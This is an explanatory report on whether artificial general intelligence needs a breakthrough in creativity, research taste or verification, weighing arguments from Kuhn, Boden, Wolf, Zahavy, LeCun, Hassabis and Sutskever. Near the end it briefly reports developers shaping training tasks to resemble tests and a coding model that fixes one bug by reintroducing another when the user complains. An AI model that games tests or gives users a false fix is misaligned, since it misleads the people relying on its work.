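# Does general intelligence need a breakthrough in creativity, taste or verification? The skeptical arguments and the evidence

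## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI researchers disagree about whether current systems, if made larger and trained for longer, will produce ideas that overturn a scientific field. Skeptics think this will first require some further invention. Their opponents expect this ability to develop the same way that earlier ones, such as writing working software, did.

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text how to continue whatever text they receive. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities. Put as premises, the skeptical argument runs:

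1. General intelligence includes the ability to produce ideas that change a field.
2. Present training does not give language models that ability.
3. More of the same training will not give it to them either.
4. So general intelligence needs something new in kind.

Whether general intelligence includes field-changing ideas is partly a matter of definition. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, thinks of AGI as a system with all the capabilities of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. That definition includes field-changing ideas, since some people, such as Einstein, have had them. But most people, including most scientists, never change a field. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, recalls a warning from Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher, against declaring that AI has failed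 because it cannot match the heights of human intelligence. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires only the abilities of a competent professional can accept the skeptics' other claims and still reject their conclusion.

Many people accept the claim about present training. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says that current models cannot make the intellectual "leap" to a new idea (reported in Imperatrice 2026, *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*). *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes the models as extraordinarily good at finding patterns and recombining existing knowledge, and contrasts this with the reframing that produced special relativity. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), which is optimistic about AGI, relays an example from Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg. They suggest that a language model given everything written about powered flight by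 the late nineteenth century, with its repeated failures and expert consensus, would conclude that powered flight was impossible. This is a thought experiment, and Felin and Holweg supply the model's answer themselves.

The skeptical argument depends mostly on the claim that more of the same training won't be enough. Models have not yet changed a field, but this is weak evidence about next year's models unless there is a reason for the gap to persist. Even if scaling up alone would fail, engineers might still close the gap by improving their methods in small steps. The skeptic therefore has to rule out both scaling up and gradual refinement to conclude that general intelligence needs a discontinuous breakthrough, meaning a method or mechanism that neither would produce.

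### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who sound as if they agree with this argument often hold quite different views about what follows from it.

The strongest version of the claim is that language models can never produce field-changing ideas. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) come close to it in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. They reason that a language model is a probability distribution over human language, so whatever it writes comes from within what people already think. They allow, however, that further training might push a model away from the human pattern. An older, related claim is that a computer can do only what its program tells it to do. Boden accepts this but denies that it settles the question, because a program may contain rules for changing itself. Her best example comes from the University of Sussex, where researchers used an evolutionary program to breed electronic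 oscillators in real hardware and unintentionally produced a primitive radio receiver, which picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. The example shows that machines can surprise their designers in fundamental ways, but it leaves open whether language models can.

A more moderate conclusion, held by François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize for progress toward AGI, is that AGI needs a new algorithm. In a podcast interview recounted by Afifi-Sabet in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he argued that language models are a dead end for AGI and have set back progress toward it by five to ten years by drawing money away from other designs. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) are more tentative, writing in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* that the training method or the architecture "may impose structural limits" on what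 the models can create.

The weakest conclusion is that progress will only be slower where new ideas matter most. One reason, which Hassabis gave in Dublin in October 2026, is that someone still has to run the experiments that check hypotheses in physics, chemistry and biology (Cybernews, *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*). Even a perfect theorist would face this delay. *The Industrialization of Research* suggests another reason, which is that AI systems will produce a great many incremental results while true revolutions become rarer.

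The rest of this report treats these three conclusions separately because different evidence bears on each. One field-changing idea from a language model would refute "never", but it would not refute "a new algorithm is needed" if the model succeeded because of a new way of learning. No single discovery can show that discoveries are arriving quickly.

Even if general intelligence needs something new, we can't infer from that how long it will take. At the same Dublin event, Hassabis said that forming the right question is harder than finding the answer, and that the human scientist still supplies the question, according to ECO's *Hassabis defende que criatividade humana continua essencial na era da IA* (2026). In an April interview he named other gaps, including continual learning from experience, memory and consistent reasoning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive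 by 2028* reports that list alongside his latest forecast of AGI within two to three years. He thinks important pieces are missing and expects researchers to find them soon.

### How language models are trained

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the collection contains the sentence "Benzene is a ring." Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behavior, so that "ring" gets a somewhat higher probability than before. For a text of T tokens, the probability that the model gives to the whole is a product:

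p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, and pretraining raises this product for the texts in the collection. Skeptics worry because chemists who wrote before anyone had proposed the ring left no such sentence to learn from. It is an open question whether a model that learned to predict their writing well would pick up enough chemistry to propose the ring itself.

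Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on text other people wrote. Suppose a developer asks a model sixteen times for a program that sorts a list of names, and three of the programs work. Training then makes answers like those three more probable and answers like the other thirteen less probable. Each answer gets a score called the reward, here 1 for a program that works and 0 for one that does not, and the developer looks for parameters that raise the model's average reward over many tasks.

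So a model can learn from a correct answer that no human ever wrote down, as long as it sometimes produces that answer and a verifier recognizes it. A verifier is any procedure that determines whether a proposed answer is right or good. For the sorting program, it might be a test suite that runs the code on lists whose correct order the developer already knows. It might also be a checking program for a proof, an experiment for a drug, or a human judge for an essay. The developer must separately decide how to turn the verifier's result into a reward. For example, a program that passes nine tests out of ten could earn 0.9 or nothing.

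Scaling means improving AI systems by increasing computation, data and model size while keeping the same basic method. For example, a developer might train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text, still to predict the next token, or run reinforcement learning on a million programming tasks instead of ten thousand. Replacing next-token prediction with another way of learning would not count as scaling.

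Agents make this line harder to draw. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that the model is still doing next-token prediction on every turn of the loop. Even when an agent writes itself a new tool, they argue, the tool comes from a model of human language and so inherits its limits. I think this step of the argument has a gap, because the output of an experiment or a running program is not a sample from human language, and it shapes what the agent does next.

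### What counts as changing a field

Two thinkers supply most of the vocabulary for this dispute. The older is Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, researchers doing normal science share a paradigm, a body of theories, methods and model achievements, and solve the puzzles it gives them. Like someone doing a crossword, they expect a solution to exist and know roughly what it will look like. An astronomer who refined Ptolemy's tables of planetary positions, which assumed a stationary earth at the center, was doing normal science. Kuhn called results that don't fit the paradigm anomalies. When they become troublesome enough, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and a crisis begins. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over,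 as when astronomers followed Copernicus and set the earth moving around the sun. This replacement of a field's basic concepts and standards is a paradigm shift.

For Kuhn, a paradigm sets the standards by which scientists judge a proposed solution. A revolution changes those standards as well as the solutions, so it is more than normal science at higher speed. No rule dictates the choice between the old paradigm and the new one, and the new one may fail to explain things that the old one explained.

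Some of this supports the skeptics, since nothing obvious would lead a system that has learned to score well by the old standard to abandon it. But Kuhn also thought that scientific training instills commitment to the reigning paradigm, and that normal science could not progress without that commitment. The scientists who overturned paradigms had this training too, so training a model on existing ideas cannot by itself rule out its doing the same.

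Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, focused more on ideas themselves than on the communities that adopt them. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. New can mean new to the person who has the idea or new in all of history, and she distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas.

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey did this when he described the heart as a pump.
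- Exploratory creativity searches a conceptual space, her term for a structured style of thought with its own rules, and finds possibilities that the rules already allowed. A family of programs called BACON did this when it recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion from data.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can form ideas they could not have formed before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé closed the string into a ring to explain benzene, and opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

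BACON shows why the skeptics care about the last of these. Its programmers had told it to look for simple mathematical relationships in its data. Boden remarks that the programs were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions", and that the real breakthrough of the early physicists may have been to ask whether mathematics describes nature at all. Franceschelli and Musolesi make a similar judgment about a much newer result, a formula in theoretical physics that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived by spotting a pattern in expressions it had simplified itself. Although the formula was new to humanity, they count it as extending a pattern rather than changing the rules of the domain, so it falls short of what the skeptics are asking for.

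Boden concedes that there is no clear-cut distinction between exploring and transforming, since any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. Someone has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. Geraint Wiggins, who works on computational creativity, goes further and treats transformation as exploration at a higher level, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden replies that exploration keeps all the initial rules of the search, while transformation changes some of them. If Wiggins is right, a larger search over a richer space might reach transformation without anything fundamentally different.

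Claims about which form is hardest for machines also call for caution. In 2009 Boden thought it was combination, because computers could produce novel pairings forever but lacked the rich store of knowledge needed to pick out the interesting ones. Language models now have a very large store of knowledge, and Shahhosseini and colleagues, surveying methods for generating scientific ideas, place most of them at the combinational or exploratory level and call transformation "still elusive". But they describe these assignments as tendencies and base them mainly on how each method works, which is weaker evidence than measuring the ideas the methods produced.

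### Creativity, taste and verification

Skeptics also disagree about whether the missing piece is creativity, taste or verification. The three are easy to confuse because a successful discovery needs all of them.

From here on, creativity means only coming up with a new concept, hypothesis or question. Boden's definition also requires the idea to be valuable. Research taste is the ability to judge, before the work is done, which questions and approaches will prove valuable. Verification means finding out afterwards whether the idea or result is right or good.

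In the benzene example, creativity is suggesting that the molecule might be a ring. Taste is choosing the ring over several rival structures as the one worth a year of laboratory time. Verification is making the compounds and comparing them with what a ring would allow.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the gap is in creativity, while Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, divides discovery into three steps and thinks the gap is in verification. Boden's examples give some support, at least for pictures, to those who think the gap is somewhere other than creativity. The artist Karl Sims wrote a program that transformed images so radically that the new images often bore no resemblance to the ones they came from. A human still had to pick the images worth keeping, because Sims could not say in advance which visual properties to favor.

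Kuhn would have objected to separating creativity, taste and verification so neatly. He denied that we can distinguish thinking up an idea from justifying it, and working scientists do both at once, discarding bad ideas half-formed. But the definitions above describe jobs, and a single ability might do several of them. Being better at one job can also reduce the need for another. A chemist who could test every structure in an afternoon would have little need for taste, but if each test took a year, she would have to choose well, and so would a machine doing the same work.

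## The view that models cannot invent new concepts or questions

The claim that machines cannot produce new concepts is older than the debate over language models. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams, who allowed that machines might contribute to normal science but saw "no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution". This doesn't prove that no mechanism exists, so recent skeptics have tried to say exactly what is missing. Some blame what developers train and test models to do, while others argue that language models lack a whole kind of reasoning.

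### Questions nobody has asked

Wolf's March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* disputes a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could fit a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf had top marks all through school and could predict what examiners would ask. But as a doctoral student he was a mediocre researcher, because he could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book and found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He concludes from this that breakthroughs come from people who ask whether all the textbooks are wrong, as Copernicus did, and that a genius is not a better version of the straight-A student.

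Wolf compares language models to straight-A students. He told Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, that models predict the most likely thing, while a great discovery is usually the most interesting thing. The tests developers use have the same bias. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two of the hardest at the time, consist of questions whose writers already knew the answers, so a model could score perfectly on both without coming up with a good question of its own.

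The point about likelihood does not settle the question, because what a model finds likely depends on the text it has just read, and reinforcement learning can make an answer likely that no person ever wrote. Models can also drop a habitual answer when a problem rules it out. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested fourteen models on problems with a standard answer, and in some versions the stated constraints ruled that answer out. Three of the models gave the standard answer in 106 of 108 calls when the constraints allowed it, and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 calls when they did not. But nobody gave Copernicus the constraint he needed, and the experiment does not show how a model would come up with one itself.

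Wolf's examples of a paradigm shift are more varied than his conclusion suggests. Copernicus changed the rules of astronomy. CRISPR, another of his examples, was a bacterial defense system that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using to edit genes. Finding a new use for a known mechanism looks more like Boden's combinational creativity. Wolf also thinks one or two such shifts happen every year. If his category is that broad, a machine could produce a paradigm shift without doing anything like what Copernicus did.

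Wolf's claim that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is out of date. *The Industrialization of Research* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that no one had thought to apply. Wolf had expected impressive proofs and said in advance that they wouldn't count. His standard for mathematics is a connection between fields that opens up a new area of research. The Erdős result connects two fields but has not yet opened up a new area.

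Wolf makes the same distinction in the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a famous and unexpected move, number 37, against a champion. Wolf calls it a straight-A answer to a question already posed by the rules of Go, and says the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent Go. Yet he describes inventing Go as exploring the landscape of possible rules for a more compelling game. That is a search, which is also how Wiggins describes transformation in general. A program can easily generate millions of rule sets, but it is much harder to tell which of the games anyone would want to play. The example therefore points to a gap in judgment at least as much as to one in creativity.

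Wolf wants developers to find incentives for models to challenge what they have learned, and tests that show whether they do. He doesn't say that language models can never ask original questions, and refinements of current training might achieve what he wants, so his argument does not by itself call for a breakthrough.

### Better predictions from the same concepts

A related argument is about concepts instead of questions. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay for Asimov Press, Djajadikerta argues that a model can keep getting better at prediction without ever reaching a simpler framework. Most machine learning reduces the error on a dataset whose variables someone chose in advance, and the model cannot change them.

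His best example is cholera. In the mid-nineteenth century the physician William Farr found that fewer Londoners died of it the higher they lived above the Thames. The low districts were closer to the contaminated river, but Farr blamed foul air, which he thought collected on low ground. A model trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighborhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest. But nobody had recorded a waterborne microbe, so improving those predictions would not have led to the idea of one.

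But the example counts equally against people, since Farr had the same records and also missed the microbe. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch established germ theory with a new kind of observation, which they got from microscopes and culture dishes. An AI agent that could order experiments might get new observations too. Language models also learn from scientists' arguments, not just their tables, so their concepts aren't limited to the columns of one dataset.

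Special relativity is a better case for Djajadikerta, because more data of the same kind would not have helped. Physicists had assumed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, but an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of the earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, which would hide the effect. Einstein discarded the ether and started from the principles that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in uniform motion. At first both theories explained the known data about equally well, so a system that selected theories only for predictive accuracy would have had no basis for choosing Einstein's. Einstein's theory was more fruitful and led to the equivalence of mass and energy.

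A developer might respond by rewarding simplicity along with accuracy. AI Feynman, a program that looks for the simplest equation that fits a dataset, recovered all 100 test equations taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software had found 71. But people had already cleaned the data and selected the variables, and they knew all 100 equations beforehand. Simplicity can also mislead. Djajadikerta gives the example of J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, which was simple and matched what physicists knew, but was wrong.

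The record of AI in physics so far fits his argument. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. Its table lists AI examples of solutions and equations, but has only a question mark for frameworks. Shalyt and colleagues also think that AI has repeated the history of physics in reverse. Early programs such as BACON looked for explicit laws, while the most prominent recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, make accurate predictions without stating any law. They attribute this shift to human incentives and practical choices. People build accurate predictors because they are useful, so the shift is little evidence of what an AI built to look for principles could do.

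Djajadikerta's most direct evidence is a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately but learned only a patchwork of regularities, with no representation of gravity. So accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model has found the underlying law. But this model was built specifically to predict orbits, and the result does not show that a language model, which can write down a theory and argue about it, has the same limit.

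### How Einstein reached general relativity

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to say what language models lack. The title comes from a diagram in a letter from Einstein to Maurice Solovine, in which a line jumps from sense experience to the axioms of a theory. Logic then leads from the axioms to consequences that can be checked against experience. Zahavy argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, even with the knowledge available to him.

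The argument uses a division of reasoning that goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and involves a general rule, a particular case and a result. Suppose the rule is that iron expands when heated.

- Deduction goes from the rule and a case to the result. The sun has heated this iron rail, so the rail has expanded. If the premises are true, the conclusion has to be.
- Induction goes from cases and results to the rule. Many rails got hot and expanded, so iron expands when it gets hot.
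- Abduction goes from the rule and a surprising result to a case that would explain it. The rail is longer than it was this morning, so something has heated it. If no known rule explains the result, abduction has to supply a new rule.

Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction. He argues that discovering general relativity required the kind of abduction that supplies a new rule.

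Induction could not have produced the theory because Newton's account of gravity left almost nothing to correct. Newton's laws involve two kinds of mass. Inertial mass is a body's resistance to acceleration, and gravitational mass is how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body,

inertial mass × acceleration = gravitational mass × g

where g is the strength of gravity at that place. If the two masses are equal, they cancel, and every body falls with the same acceleration. Newton confirmed the equality to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to about one part in a billion. Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its error, so when the error is already close to zero there is almost no push in any direction, and certainly none toward a new theory of space and time.

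Astronomers knew of one anomaly, a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, and explained it by supposing that an undiscovered planet, named Vulcan, was near the sun. Zahavy expects that an AI looking for the most compact description of the data would also have chosen a fix like Vulcan over a new geometry, because the new geometry complicates the description before simplifying it.

Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it needs axioms to start from. Here Zahavy concedes a great deal. By 1913 Einstein had a list of requirements for his theory. With the mathematician Marcel Grossmann he had also found the right mathematical object, the Riemann curvature tensor, which measures how spacetime curves. They abandoned it because they wrongly believed that it contradicted Newton's law in the case of weak, unchanging gravity, and the mistake cost Einstein two years. In November 1915 he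 returned to his earlier approach and submitted four papers in four weeks, the last of which contained the finished field equations:

Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖ R = −κ Tᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive these equations from Einstein's assumptions, and that current systems could in principle have caught the 1913 mistake. If he is right, a machine could have done much of Einstein's work after 1912.

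The machine would still lack an idea Einstein had in 1907, which he called the happiest thought of his life. He realized that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. If a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space lets go of two different objects, the floor reaches both at the same moment, so they seem to her to fall together, just as they would on earth. Einstein concluded that nobody inside the box could tell acceleration from gravity, which is known as the equivalence principle.

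Zahavy calls Einstein's method manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for forming hypotheses by working with a mental model. Einstein simulated what the physicist would feel and then looked for the best explanation of this imagined observation. Language models have learned the words of physics but have never felt weight or acceleration, so Zahavy considers them "structurally incapable" of this jump.

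Zahavy's remedy is a world model that learns to predict how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. An AI connected to a good one could cut the cable of a simulated elevator and see what happens. He adds that inventors may need strong convictions to test in such a simulation, like Kepler's belief in the sun's central place.

The physicist David Deutsch has a related view, that creativity means conjecturing explanations rather than extracting them from data. The story of the falling man fits this view well, but the view doesn't establish where conjectures come from or whether a machine needs physical experience to make them.

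### Whether Einstein had an error signal

Zahavy's own account of Einstein's work contains an error signal, although he says Einstein had none. Newton's gravity acted directly across a distance, while Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism worked through continuous fields. Einstein found this division unacceptable, and Zahavy says it motivated his search. Zahavy also grants that an AI could plausibly notice such a conflict by searching the literature for inconsistencies, such as the one between the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time. So even when two theories each predict almost perfectly, a contradiction between them can give a learner something to work on. A developer could reward a system for finding such contradictions.

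Zahavy answers that identifying an error is not the same as fixing it, and the rival proposals of Lorentz and Einstein show that he is right. But he then says that proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations is "fundamentally a deduction", and so the kind of task AI is good at. By his own definition, a deduction guarantees its conclusion. Nothing guarantees that gravity resembles electromagnetism, so the proposal is a guess by analogy. If AI can make that guess, it can already take one of the creative steps toward a new theory.

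Another clue was also in print. Newton's theory predicted almost everything correctly, but it relied on the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, a coincidence it did not explain. Einstein described his happiest thought as the moment when this peculiar experimental law took on a deep physical meaning. Although he used an imagined fall to explain it, the fact itself was already known.

The argument from near-zero error also does not fit language models, which learn to predict text rather than the motions of bodies. The physics texts of the period included objections to the theory as well as accounts of its successes. Zahavy notes that earlier work by Ernst Mach had convinced Einstein that observers in uniform motion should have no special status.

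Even the Vulcan example fits awkwardly with the claim that AI lacks abduction. The astronomers had a rule, Newton's law, and a surprising result, Mercury's drift, and they inferred an unseen planet that would explain it. That is abduction as Peirce defined it, so an AI that would have proposed Vulcan does not lack abduction altogether. Zahavy seems to accept this. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he concedes language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching a patient's symptoms to a disease, but distinguishes it from the manipulative kind. The abstract of the version for the ICML machine learning conference, *Position: LLMs can't jump*, still uses the phrase "structurally incapable".

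The remaining dispute is therefore whether language models can invent a cause for which language has no template yet. The equivalence principle is an odd example of such a cause. The thought was new, but Einstein could state it in words physicists already used, so it is not obvious that a system confined to language could never have put them together.

### Whether the jump needs a body

Zahavy infers what any inventor needs from how one inventor, Einstein, worked. Einstein's case shows at most that imagining a physical experience is one way to reach a new axiom. Several replies from the summer of 2026 look for other ways.

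Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use the birth of quantum theory. In 1900 Max Planck was trying to explain the radiation that a hot body gives off. Classical physics implied that the body should radiate an infinite amount of energy. Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in separate units of size

E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a new constant of nature. High-frequency radiation then needs large units of energy, which are rarely available, and the infinity disappears. Neither the data nor classical theory contained this assumption, and Planck reached it through mathematics, without imagining any bodily experience. Balani and Panda may overstate how much the infinity drove him, since by their own account he already had a formula that fitted the measurements and was looking for a theory behind it. For their purpose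 that doesn't matter, because neither motive requires a body.

Balani and Panda think that a system will give up a basic rule only if it loses energy when it makes errors. They think language models lose no energy this way, and they don't conclude that these models can jump. They cite tests by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 100 percent on familiar tasks to 17 percent on unfamiliar ones, while the entropy of its output, a measure of its uncertainty, barely changed, so its uncertainty did not track its mistakes. The tests don't show that errors must use up energy before anyone can invent an axiom, and Balani and Panda say they haven't tested their proposal.

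In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) describes giving a model that handles both images and text a figure from research on gravitational memory, a lasting effect of passing gravitational waves. The model proposed that the figure's central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from slight distortions in images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer calls this identity abduction, the hypothesis that two structures from separate fields are the same object. He thinks a good diagram can show what the structures share, and that a reasoner doesn't need a body to see it. Balani and Panda point out that the equivalence principle may itself be an identity abduction, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity.

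Farmer uses his example only to refute a claim of impossibility, and one real counterexample is enough for that. But it is a single episode, and he had not yet run the blinded test he proposes across several models. Both structures were also already familiar to specialists, so a skeptic can say that the model recognized a connection without inventing a concept. Farmer also argues, independently of this episode, that if Zahavy means only that scientific concepts must originally come from beings with bodies, language models already meet that condition because they learn from what such beings wrote.

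A third reply, by Zheng-Xin as Balani and Panda report it, is that general relativity does not depend on anyone imagining a fall, because Feynman later reached the same field equations largely by deduction. He started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as a force carried by a massless particle, the graviton. But Feynman already knew the result he was aiming for and used physics that did not exist in 1907, so his derivation doesn't show that Einstein could have managed without the thought experiment.

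Researchers may also be able to write down some of Einstein's habits. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) encodes aspects of his style of discovery as explicit rules for forming concepts, to help build assistants for human theorists. But such rules are easier to extract from a known success than to write before it.

The case for physical simulation is weaker outside physics. Djajadikerta notes that Darwin took ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's work on competition for resources. Darwin could find both in books, and a language model has read far more books than he did. Zahavy himself limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics the simulation would have to be of abstract structures. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) takes up his question for mathematics.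 It describes four routes to new mathematical content and leaves open whether each is abduction.

None of these replies shows that a language model could have come up with the equivalence principle, but they undermine the reason for thinking that a model's structure rules this out. Without that reason, Zahavy's position is close to that of Anderson and Abrahams, who saw no mechanism by which a machine could do it.

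### What a world model would add

Zahavy began his inquiry after Hassabis described scientific invention as the highest form of creativity, and the two have similar ideas about what it requires. In *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, June 2026), Hassabis said that a truly creative system would form a new concept, not just extrapolate from what people already know. To pass his proposed "Einstein test", a model would have to rediscover relativity from the evidence Einstein had. He also said that "imagination is a type of simulation", which lets a mind try out many possibilities before it chooses one. But he is less certain than Zahavy that present methods will fall short. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as giving a roughly 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

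Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, is the most prominent advocate of world models. According to Transformer, he thinks scaling language models will not be enough to reach human-level AI. He proposes a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which compresses what it observes into an abstract description that leaves out unimportant detail, instead of predicting every word or pixel. LeCun wants to pair it with a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons in new situations. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, moved specific objects on command although it had never seen them.

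LeCun's argument is mainly about learning and planning. If he is right, AI needs a new design to understand cause and effect or to learn a physical skill from little experience. But moving an unfamiliar object is very different from inventing a new concept of space, and his results so far don't show whether the same design would help AI invent such concepts.

It is also unclear how far language models lack world models. In 2022 researchers trained a small one on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Its internal activity still represented the board, and it used this representation to play. Transformer also describes a later experiment in which a model learned to give nearly flawless driving directions for New York City, but its internal map of the city was full of impossible routes. So learning to predict sequences well sometimes produces a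 coherent picture of the world behind them, but not always.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, also expects language models to fall short. He compares them to a very dense net that will always have small holes, and he wants to combine them with a symbolic system, which would give the AI explicit concepts that it can rearrange after training. The company says that in an early demonstration its platform designed a strong, flexible, light sheet by suggesting a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists then gave the problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar design. Scientists had been publishing on such lattices for decades, so it is hard to say whether either system invented anything.

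Current world models are a poor substitute for Einstein's imagination. Google's Genie 3 generates environments from a written description, but they last only a few minutes and let an agent do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, which builds world models, has written that their output shows what a viewer would see, not what is there. An AI investigating gravity in one of these worlds would learn mostly how falling objects look.

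A much better simulator would still supply only part of the jump. Zahavy identifies the critical bottleneck as translating simulation into formal axioms, which a simulator doesn't do. Suppose an AI ran the experiment of the accelerating box in a simulation that followed Newton's laws perfectly. It would see the two objects meet the floor together, as those laws predict, and would still have to recognize this unsurprising result as a clue to the nature of gravity. Physicists had bodies, and had known for more than two centuries that all objects fall at the same rate, before Einstein used that fact as the starting point for a new theory.

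## The view that models lack research taste

Some skeptics think AI systems lack research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Einstein needed it to pick one fact, out of everything physicists knew in 1907, as worth years of work. The skeptics' argument would hold even if a model could produce any number of new concepts, because someone would still have to decide which ones deserved the effort.

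### Four kinds of decision

A researcher who trains language models first chooses a problem, such as why models need so many more examples than people do. Then she chooses an approach, such as changing the training data or the design of the network, and an experiment, preferably one that will teach her something whatever the result. When several runs fail in a row, she has to decide whether to keep looking for a bug or give up on the approach.

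Neel Nanda mentors new researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), he treats research decisions, such as which problem to work on and which experiment to run, as one broad skill, and thinks that getting better at one kind often helps with the rest. But some kinds take much longer to learn than others. Researchers usually find out within minutes or days that an experiment was badly designed, but may take months or years to find out that a problem was badly chosen. Nanda compares acquiring taste to training a neural network on very little data. A model could therefore become good at choosing experiments long before it became good at choosing problems.

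Skeptics separate taste from problem-solving because a stated problem comes with a way to recognize success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which its Claude models must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while the code still passes the same checks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But people at Anthropic had already decided what to speed up and how to measure it. The company still counts choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognizing a dead end as human strengths. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, a proposed catalogue of AI research tasks, likewise lists "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next" as different uses of AI.

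Solving problems isn't cleanly separate from choosing them, though. Anyone who solves a hard problem makes many unstated choices along the way, such as which intermediate result to prove first or which explanation of a bug to test, so a model that finds a long proof has already shown some judgment. Choosing a problem may differ mainly in how long it takes to find out whether the choice was right. Anthropic's models have been improving at picking the next step in a research session. Whether that skill carries over to choosing problems depends on how well the models generalize.

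### Sutskever and the age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks models generalize badly. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that AI researchers tried out ideas from 2012 to 2020, then spent roughly 2020 to 2025 scaling up one recipe, pretraining. Companies liked the recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. So he thinks the field has returned to an age of research, with much bigger computers.

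Sutskever explains the weakness by comparing two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and says models resemble the first, only more so. Developers may make this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want models to score well on. He gives the example of a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another and, when the user complains, brings back the first.

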